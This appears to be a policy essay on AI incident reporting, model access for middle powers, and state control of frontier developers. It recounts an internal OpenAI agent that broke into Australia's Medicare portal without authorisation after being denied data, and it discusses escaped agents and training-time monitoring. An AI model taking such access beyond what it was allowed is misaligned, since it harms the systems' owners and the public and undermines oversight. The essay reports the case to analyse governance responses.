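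Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The 2024 talks had stalled over export controls, so leaving chips out of the September talks probably helped. The first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so a quarrel over tariffs could still interrupt the talks on safety.

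### What would the incident channel carry?

The governments still have to decide which incidents to report, and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* collects several suggestions. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects these to include cases where an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks the two sides would concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and says anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach the two leaders quickly.

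Triolo's threshold would produce more messages, many about minor break-ins, but also earlier warnings. Under Chan's, officials might wait until a hospital had closed. A sensible compromise would be to report any agent still active outside its developer's control, even if it has done no damage, and leave contained incidents for a periodic summary.

Warning another country about an escaped agent requires little of the sender and may prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might mistake the break-in for an attack by the US government. A prompt warning could correct this mistake if they believed it. They would be more likely to believe it if the channel had a record of accurate reports about smaller incidents, and if the warning included technical details they could check themselves. But those details might reveal secrets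 about how an unreleased model works.

Neither government can warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo points out that both would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. The World Internet Conference report found that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near-misses. The United States still relies on state laws and voluntary federal guidance. If a developer were as slow as OpenAI was over Hugging Face and the Australian breach, a Chinese power company would probably discover the intruder before the US government could warn it.

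## What can governments without a leading developer do?

Most countries have no frontier developer. Their hospitals, banks and ministries use American or Chinese models, and an agent that escapes in California can reach their networks as easily as it can reach American ones. But their governments seldom see a model before its release and have few ways to put pressure on a developer. They can also lose access suddenly, as they did in June 2026, when a US export order cut them off from two models overnight. And they can learn of security incidents late. In September 2026, OpenAI told Australia about a break-in that had happened almost twelve weeks earlier.

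### From the Medicare portal to the prime minister

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual public safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without a password. The agent read parts of program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

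The government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and texts about the case on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* arranges them into a timeline, which shows what happened in the 92 days from the break-in until the prime minister's office was first told about it.

| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| From the break-in until OpenAI had recorded it, by 12 August | At most 54 |
| Until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on 10 September | At least 29 |
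| Until the prime minister's office heard, on 19 September | 9 |

A law with New York's 72-hour limit would have cut the second delay to three days, but it would not have shortened the first, when OpenAI had not yet noticed the break-in.

Australia caused the third delay. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at Services Australia read the message for about 35 hours. Staff rated the impact as low, took the portal offline on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. They had not told Australia's new AI Safety Institute by 19 September, when a minister's adviser texted to ask whether anyone had. Services Australia's security chief also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, so both Services Australia and OpenAI had an interest in silence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made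 the case public in late September.

### OpenAI in Sydney

On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee. Sam Altman had declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon said the company had waited for more facts, and had learned that sharing partial information was better. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email.

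OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training, and an alarm sounds if one uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had allowed the company to warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. If the monitoring works, it shortens the time before the company notices an incident, which no reporting law can do. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar Australian case.

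Australia has to take such searches largely on trust. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models review about 50 petabytes of data. At $15 million a month, that is more than the American testing centre's annual appropriation. The official account changed as OpenAI searched further. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that when Albanese announced the Medicare case, ministers knew of three other websites and described the agents' activity there as normal. By the hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five.

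### A regulator that does not exist yet

In July, before his government knew about the break-in, Albanese had announced an Office of AI and plans for national standards, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. On 10 November he added a safety regulator and accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. The regulator could penalise companies that ignore safety duties, refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

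Two of the ideas would apply to models that never go on sale, like the one that opened the Medicare files. Developers might have to maintain safety controls at every stage of development, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*. They might also be criminally liable if their model caused harm that they had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

None of this is law yet, and the government plans to introduce its bill in 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026), the review recommends that officials "consider" reporting rules and sets no start date. The federal police have not investigated OpenAI, because they received no formal report of a crime. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate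 incidents.

Better basic security might have stopped this agent. The portal was an old system, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Earlier in 2026, the government had told its agencies that they "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models" to stay protected, according to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*. It pointed them instead to the Signals Directorate's standard list of precautions.

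That advice is right about old portals but less convincing about flaws nobody has found yet. In October several Australian government websites went offline for urgent repairs after researchers abroad used AI to find weaknesses in a popular programming language. Australia needs access to good models to find vulnerabilities with AI before others do, which home affairs minister Tony Burke has since said it must be able to do.

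### Five months' wait for Mythos

Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations, and Britain's AISI tested it. That April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The European Commission's AI Office was in regular contact with the company but would not say whether it had seen Mythos.

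In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos* reports that the two sides then had to agree on terms, including how far Anthropic could see into European systems while ENISA used the model. Anthropic also needed the American government's permission, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. The export order of 12 June interrupted the talks. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including the American companies Cisco and Dragos, kept the preview version throughout.

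| 2026 | Version | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | Selected companies, mostly American, and Britain's AISI |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American companies and institutions |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Approved partners, and American testers before release, but not AISI |
| 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA, which did not get 5.1 |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 | Verified cyber defenders in the American public sector |

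The June figure comes from The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026), and the September terms come from Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Anthropic announced the latest version in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

If open-weight models trailed Mythos by the four to seven months that AISI measured for cyber tasks, ENISA's five-month wait would have used up most or all of its head start over attackers.

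Even Britain's access was insecure. Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not tested before release, and British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. After reports that the White House had restricted British access, the AI minister said on 12 October that Britain would keep it (Japan Today, *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*). Later that month, Japan was still asking for access to American models to look for flaws in government systems, according to AzerNEWS's *Japan may seek expanded access to US AI models*.

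### Testing, market access and national models

Governments in this position have four main strategies, which they can combine.

| Strategy | Rough cost | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Specialise in testing | £66 million a year in Britain | Early access to many models, which a developer can refuse |
| Use market access as leverage | Officials to enforce the rules, and perhaps later product launches | EU agency got one version of Mythos after five months |
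| Build national computers and models | Billions of dollars for one leading computing cluster | Some alternatives, but no proven equal of the American models |
| Pool resources with other countries | The same billions, shared | A proposal |

Testing is the cheapest option. A country that can't afford an institute like AISI could hire ten specialists for about $3.5 million a year, based on the American estimate of $350,000 each. They could focus on testing something developers do badly, such as safeguards in a local language, and trade their results with other members of the international network. The team would also need a place in its government's emergency plans, which Australia's AI Safety Institute did not have in September.

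Market access gives the European Union more leverage than Australia because developers shut out of the EU would lose far more customers. But the Mythos case is weak evidence that this leverage works. ENISA got access to Mythos 39 days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, but the negotiations had begun months earlier and the American restrictions had since ended. OpenAI also gave ENISA GPT-6 Astra to test, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Both companies may have given access simply to gain European goodwill.

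Even if Australia had banned ChatGPT, an agent on a computer in California could still have opened the Medicare portal. An offence based on the harm, such as the one Australia is considering, avoids this problem. But a court can collect a fine more easily from a company with offices and customers in the country, which is one reason to want developers to invest there. The government hopes that companies that train models in Australia will give it more "access and influence". The companies want looser copyright rules in return, but the government has refused. A government that is trying to attract a developer's investment may also hesitate to fine it.

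Building national models costs far more. In one database of AI computers, the G7 countries other than the United States together had the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. Smaller national projects can still provide a fallback. Constantin (2026) reports in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that Tokyo's Sakana AI and the Chinese company 360 Security each launched a model during the June export ban and presented it as an alternative to Mythos. These launches show that there was demand for alternatives, but not that the models were as good as Mythos.

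### The Oxford blueprint

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025) argues that several countries could reach the frontier together. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the memo, whose 29 authors include the Canadian deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and a former principal scientific adviser to India's government. The memo uses the term "bridge powers" for countries with substantial AI talent and computing power but too little of either to stay at the frontier alone.

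They argue that these countries face a choice between dependency and weakness. If they rely on foreign models, the supplier's government can restrict access or exploit their data. If they avoid such models, their economies and armed forces fall behind. The June order, issued seven months after the memo, supports the first half of the argument, although the order lasted only 18 days.

The partnership would have a few central laboratories and use computers in several countries. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to use the models. Pooling makes sense because training a model costs the same however many countries share it, while each country's bill for using AI grows with its number of users.

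The memo projects how much the leaders will spend:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Leading computing cluster | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Europe plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 advanced chips each by 2027, and the EU has committed more than €20 billion, according to the memo. At an assumed $1.15 to the euro, €20 billion is $23 billion, roughly the price of one leading cluster in 2028, but the chips would be spread over five sites and would have other users. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend more than $23 billion every two weeks in 2026.

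The projections may also be too low. They extrapolate from past trends, and according to the memo's notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, four to nine times the projected amount.

The partnership would therefore probably lag behind the leader. The projected cost of a leading training run grows 2.4-fold each year. With half the leader's budget, the partnership would be spending what the leader had spent nine or ten months earlier. With a quarter, the gap would be about 19 months. Cheaper chips and clever engineering could narrow the gap, as DeepSeek's success with a small budget suggests, but the leaders can use the same methods.

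Talent is a smaller obstacle than it first appears. Paying 200 researchers $1 million a year each would cost 3 percent as much as the training run projected for 2028. Abecassis and colleagues calculate that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left those countries long ago and have well-paid jobs in California, so it doesn't show how many would accept an invitation from the partnership.

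The plan also depends on chips sold mostly by American companies, as the memo's notes acknowledge. A government that can cut off access to Mythos could also cut off the chips needed to build its replacement.

Bridge powers could plausibly build a very good model, but it is implausible that they could stay at the frontier with the money now committed. A model ten months behind the frontier might even be worse than a Chinese model that anyone can download for free. Abecassis and colleagues reply that governments may stop the release of open-weight models once these become dangerous enough. If that happened, a somewhat outdated model that no outsider could cut off would be valuable. The partnership is therefore better justified as insurance, and members should decide how much they would pay for that before they commit to a race. In Armstrong and his co-authors' model of an AI race, an extra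 competitor also raises the risk of disaster, so the partnership would need to be more careful than the companies it was chasing.

### Using AI or owning it

The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, advises most countries not to join the race to build frontier AI. Its paper *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026) defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices in a world where everyone depends on others. The paper argues that a country that owns a mediocre model but hardly uses AI would be less sovereign than one that uses the best foreign models throughout its hospitals and ministries. It recommends that governments secure access to frontier models, pool demand across departments to bargain for better terms, and build systems that can switch between suppliers.

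Access to foreign AI technology comes with political conditions. The United Arab Emirates got American computing power by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China. Singapore deals with both American and Chinese suppliers to spread its risk.

The paper appeared in January 2026, before the first Mythos model, and its advice to secure "predictable access" now looks harder to follow. Anthropic could promise a customer in Tokyo or Canberra uninterrupted service, but the contract would not bind the Commerce Department. Song and colleagues also recommend keeping enough computing power at home for essential services, and the June order makes that the most urgent part of their advice. For a hospital system, it might mean keeping an open-weight model on domestic computers and practising the switch to it once a year. The hospital would get somewhat worse results during a cut-off,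 but it would not have to wait for Washington to reverse the decision.

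## Should the state direct or run frontier development itself?

Testing, reporting rules and emergency orders leave companies in charge of building frontier models. A government could go further by buying shares in a developer, telling it what to research, or moving frontier development into a single national project.

Soft nationalisation means that the state gains more control over private developers without owning them. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, predicts that the United States will tighten control in stages and consider a takeover only if those stages fail or a crisis strikes. The table compares American actions with these stages.

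| Stage | What the state gains | American steps by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports and early access | Voluntary agreements with five developers, and a voluntary 30-day review |
| Conditional permission | A say in who gets a model, and when | The export order on Mythos and Fable, and the limited launch of GPT-5.6 |
| Operational integration | Secure versions for its own use, and first call on chips and power | Frontier models on classified networks, and Anthropic engineers inside the NSA |
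| Takeover | Ownership or full control | None |

Washington has not followed this sequence. Its defence and intelligence agencies were using Claude two years before the export order. The government can take a model off the market, but it still relies on developers' goodwill to see their models, because no federal law requires developers to show them.

### A stake in the companies

The US government held stakes in 41 companies by late 2026, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Earlier administrations mostly bought shares during wars or financial crises, with approval from Congress, but the Trump administration has acted without that approval. Its largest investment is a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, for up to $8.9 billion.

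None of the 41 is a frontier developer, but both Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders favour partial public ownership of AI companies, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When Time magazine asked Trump about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman has reportedly discussed offering the government 5 percent of OpenAI and wants other developers to put similar stakes into a public fund, according to *‘Maybe I should do it’* (Mint, 2026).

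Such a fund would give the public a share of the profits, but officials would not learn from it whether a model is safe, because shareholders receive financial accounts, not test results. The fund would also give the government a reason to be lenient. Suppose the government owned 5 percent of a developer worth $1 trillion. If a damning test result cut the share price by 10 percent, the Treasury would lose $5 billion on paper, 500 times the testing centre's annual appropriation.

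A government's special rights in a company matter more than the size of its stake. The U.S. government's "golden share" in U.S. Steel lets it veto some corporate decisions. In China, state investors bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats. Governments can sometimes influence a company without owning shares. Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November, less than two weeks after removing him, and Mint reports that the White House had allegedly lobbied hard for his return.

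A government can also try to steer research. The Genesis Mission, for example, is a federal programme that applies AI to science. Several leading developers have committed $2.4 billion in computing to it, according to *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall. This helps public science, but it is about a third of one percent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest in 2026, too little to change what the industry builds.

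The column proposes that the White House go much further and persuade each developer to use at least 75 percent of its computing power to serve customers and researchers instead of building successor models. Embedded evaluators would check compliance. This would be difficult because a model uses the same chips in much the same way whether it is writing code for a bank or for the next model, so evaluators would have to know who set each task and why.

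### How China steers its developers

China's leading AI developers are mostly private companies too, but the state has many more ways to influence them. The Cairo Review calls the result "state steering".

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities before they reach the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed the national filing.

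A technical standard published in February 2024 explains how to carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks, starting with content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. A company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the forbidden questions it is given and no more than 5 percent of the harmless ones.

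The state also supplies money and computing power. State-backed investors set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan (roughly $8 billion) in January 2025. Government planners want state-owned companies to build more computing centres, and the current five-year plan covers public purchasing and leasing of computing power, according to The Cairo Review. Developers that rent chips from the state have a strong reason to follow its guidance.

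China tightened its restrictions on people and deals in 2026. Beijing already limited foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. In September officials began telling some founders and executives that their spouses and children also needed permission to travel abroad, even for short trips, according to unnamed people cited in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Separate rules on exit bans took effect on 15 September and cover cases from criminal investigations to possible breaches of technological security. The government also ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents, and moved to limit American investment in sensitive technology companies.

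Within these limits, developers still choose their own model designs, compete for customers and publish model weights for anyone to download. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that the developers are deeply involved in China's military industry, but in 2025 an American official accused DeepSeek of supporting Chinese military and intelligence operations.

Beijing has a practical reason for restraint, because a takeover could drive away the researchers who make a company worth controlling. Travel limits carry the same risk on a smaller scale, since ambitious engineers may leave the country before they become important enough to need permission.

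### Does steering tell Beijing more?

On paper, Chinese officials can learn a great deal. Under the 2023 measures, a company must explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help.

There is little public evidence of what Chinese officials know. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA, Gizmodo reported in September that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude. If the report is right, the regulator had not learned from the filing system where users' questions were going. A single second-hand report is weak evidence, though, and the investigation also suggests that the regulator can demand answers once it becomes suspicious.

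The Chinese rules exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, so Chinese officials may have the same blind spot about internal models that worries AISI's leaders. The required tests concentrate on what a chatbot writes, and a company could pass them without finding out whether its model can break into a network.

China's system also did not produce models that reliably refuse dangerous requests, as the American testing centre's jailbreak test of DeepSeek showed. DeepSeek's own chatbot may have extra filters, but people who download the model don't get them. China can compel its developers to do more than the United States can, but it has not shown that it understands their models better.

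### The case for one American project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a central project in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge by about 2027 or 2028 and that a few hundred leading researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined a joint venture in which AI and cloud companies would work for the government much as Lockheed Martin does, and he did not expect officials to seize companies.

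A few months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes the phrase as a sign that the government may seek more control. But the commission proposed long-term contracts and funding for private companies, along with top priority for their supplies. This would have been an enormous procurement programme that left the companies in private hands.

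Supporters of a central project give three main reasons for it.

RAND, a research organisation, has defined five levels of security against theft of model weights. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and levels 4 and 5 are meant to stop hostile states. No company had reached level 3 in 2024, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). At the highest levels, staff might need security clearances and permission to attend foreign conferences, and might have to work in windowless offices without their phones. If only one company imposed these rules, it would lose researchers to its competitors.

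**Domestic racing.** If OpenAI and Anthropic were part of one project, neither could gain customers by cutting a test short, and the project could use the whole American lead over China for safety work.

**Democratic control.** *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) criticises most comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons but accepts that the heads of a few companies make decisions that could eventually harm millions of people, much as an American president can order a nuclear strike alone. OpenAI accepts part of this argument in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, which argues that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules and that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

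Less drastic measures could achieve each of these aims. Congress could require every frontier developer to meet level 4 and direct security agencies to help them. A common limit on the pace of development would end the race among companies without merging them. A statute could specify who may release a dangerous model. Preventing theft is the hardest aim to achieve this way, because five companies have five sets of buildings, staff and computers to protect, and a spy needs to get into only one.

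Gibbons's comparison can also be used to argue against a central project. Many Americans dislike the president's sole power to launch nuclear weapons, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Replacing five chief executives with one president would concentrate power further unless other people could veto the president's decisions.

### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes sharing the project with allies and companies. The United States, liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, and companies such as Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic would jointly pay for the computers and carry out frontier training runs. The partners would begin with a pilot, add money if it worked, and later absorb the remaining frontier projects.

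His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different amounts and got different levels of access. The computers would be in the United States, American security agencies would guard them, and Washington would make the final decisions. Allies could object, or leave and take their resources with them. The threat to leave would give them some leverage, because Dutch and Taiwanese companies make machines and chips that an American project would need.

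Belfield ranks three types of project on seven qualities:

| Project | Comes first for | Comes second for | Comes last for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run by companies | Feasibility | Avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace, preventing misuse | Legitimacy, security, safety |
| Run by one country | Security | Legitimacy, safety, feasibility | Avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace, preventing misuse |
| Shared with allies | Legitimacy, safety, avoiding rivalry, keeping the peace, preventing misuse | Security | Feasibility |

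The allied project ranks first on five of the seven criteria, but the rankings are one researcher's judgement and don't show how far apart the options are. Feasibility also matters in a different way from the other criteria, because a project that never starts cannot be safe or peaceful.

One argument for including allies is that China would have less reason to fear a surprise attack if all the project's partners had to know about it. Belfield also expects officials who must explain their plans to partners to make fewer reckless decisions than officials who only give orders.

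Events in 2026 have made the plan harder to carry out. After the June export order and ENISA's long wait for Mythos, allies would probably want a treaty guaranteeing them access before they contributed anything. The Manhattan Project also gives them reason for caution, because Britain and Canada gave it research and scientists, but the United States excluded them from its decisions and denied them the bomb after the war.

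### Building in a way to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a central project is wise. She asks how to make one less dangerous, and bases seven "safety features" partly on interviews with specialists:

1. Reporting: technical teams report to the leadership at fixed intervals, after each set increase in computing power and whenever a listed dangerous ability appears. Staff can dissent through a representative who keeps them anonymous.
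2. Pauses: both engineers and leaders can stop work in an emergency, and each new stage requires a written case that it is safe.
3. A board: technical experts have legal authority from Congress to reject a training run or a model's access to new systems.
4. Audit: internal auditors examine how managers handle risk, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe.
5. Geopolitics: specialists follow rival projects and prepare for stolen weights, military threats and attempts by insiders to seize power.
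6. Verification: engineers develop ways to check compliance with a future treaty.
7. Automated research: the board limits what AI systems may do when they help to build their successors.

The reporting rules address a weakness that OpenAI's agents exposed in 2026, when some staff knew about the misused package server but word did not reach the leaders responsible. Hastings-Woodhouse cites CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence, as a precedent. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

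The board is the most important feature, and the easiest to undermine. Its members would have to stop a project that the president had promised would beat China. If the president could dismiss them at will, they would be as vulnerable as Collin Burns, who lost his job at the testing centre after four days. Congress would need to protect them from dismissal, and the courts would have to uphold that protection.

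She also describes how a government might create such a project without buying any companies. It could try to use the Defense Production Act to claim so many chips for its own contracts that nobody else could train a frontier model. Lawyers disagree about whether this would work, especially without Congress's approval.

### Who could misuse the project?

Seizing power illegally normally takes many helpers, including soldiers, police officers and officials, and each of them can refuse. AI agents that could do their jobs would weaken that check. A single project would put the most capable agents under one chain of command, with no rival of similar strength to expose or resist a coup.

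This worry leads some forecasters to recommend almost the opposite of a central project. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In its later scenario, *AI 2040*, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Open research would make it much harder to build a secretly loyal model. But criminals and hostile states would also learn how to build powerful models, so the plan depends on an international agreement that limits what they could do with that knowledge.

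Supporters of a central project reply that a chief executive could misuse a model too, and would face weaker checks than a president, who is constrained by courts, elections and Congress. This is a good argument for public authority over AI, but judges, voters and legislators can only check what they know about. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter calling for slower development, according to Townhall. Employees of a classified project could hardly have published such a letter, and might have gone to prison for explaining their reasons in detail.

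Technology might help a little. Belfield describes chips that would begin a training run only after several parties had approved it with cryptographic keys. If Congress or an ally held one key, a president could not secretly have a new model trained. But the keys would not prevent misuse of existing models.

### Talent, rivals and competence

Other objections concern whether the project would work. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* compares it to the protected monopolies of the past, whose markets stagnated. The institute expects AI companies under state control to compete for officials' favour instead of customers. A single project might also commit to one technical approach, with no competitor to show that another worked better.

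Many researchers would refuse to join a nationalised project, or would not qualify. Security rules could exclude foreign citizens, and a government salary could not replace shares worth millions. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, by Belfield's estimate, and seizing them would lead to years in court. These objections to nationalisation are strong, but they apply less to a partnership in which companies keep their profits. Such a partnership would, however, keep some of the commercial pressure that a central project is meant to remove.

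China would probably respond to an openly declared American project. The Cairo Review warns that each country already treats the other's growing control over AI companies as proof of a military programme. Chinese analysts cite the Anthropic engineers at the NSA, while American analysts assume that the state effectively controls Chinese developers. An American project would confirm the Chinese view and might persuade Beijing to take over its own developers. One reply is that a single project is easier to bargain over than five companies, but this is true only if Washington wants a bargain, and a project founded to win a race would start with the opposite purpose.

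Finally, the government would need people who could run a frontier developer. Belfield notes that the United States has had little experience of large state-run projects for decades, and the F-35 fighter programme is notorious for delays and cost overruns. The government has not managed to fund and staff its own testing centre properly, so it is poorly prepared to run a developer.

### What Los Alamos shows

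Supporters of state-run development usually answer doubts about the government's competence by citing the Manhattan Project. It tested an atomic bomb less than three years after General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942, and employed well over 100,000 people at its peak.

The Manhattan Project shows that a state can bring money and talent together quickly. It is weaker evidence that officials can do technical work themselves, because contractors did much of it. The University of California ran Los Alamos, and the chemical company DuPont built and operated the plutonium reactors at Hanford.

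The starting point was also different, because there was no commercial market for atomic bombs in 1942. Groves had no shareholders to compensate and no customers to cut off, and without the government the work would have had no funding. The project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together plan to invest that much in less than three weeks. A central AI project could add secrecy and control, but private investors already supply the money and speed.

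The Manhattan Project's secrecy kept information from American voters more effectively than from the Soviet Union. Officials hid the project's funds from the cabinet, the vice president and most of Congress, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed its designs to Moscow. The Soviet Union tested a close copy of the plutonium bomb in 1949.

The project was also hard to stop. Fear of a German bomb had justified it, but by late 1944 there was good evidence that Germany was not close to building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left, but almost everyone else carried on. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and dozens of colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it a chance to surrender. The petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. This history supports Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals for a protected dissent channel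 and a board that can halt the work when the reason for it disappears.

The weapons laboratories that grew out of the project are a more useful model. The government owns the sites and the weapons, while contractors employ the scientists and can pay them outside the civil service scale. A state programme doesn't have to rely on one team. In 1952 the government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos. The directors of the three weapons laboratories must give the government a written assessment of the weapons every year, which makes named experts answerable for a judgement about safety.

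Contractors make mistakes too. Los Alamos packed a drum of radioactive waste with the wrong absorbent, and in 2014 it burst in an underground store in New Mexico, which then closed for almost three years. The laboratories' task is also easier than that of frontier developers in one respect, because weapon designs change slowly while developers replace their models every few months.

A sensible first step would be to use this arrangement for testing and storage, and leave development to the companies. A contractor could run a government-owned site, hire specialists at competitive salaries and protect model weights to RAND's highest security level. The site would resemble the secure core facility the Federation of American Scientists proposed. If a developer built a model it could not protect from a hostile state, officials would have a safe place to put it and people who knew how to handle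 it.
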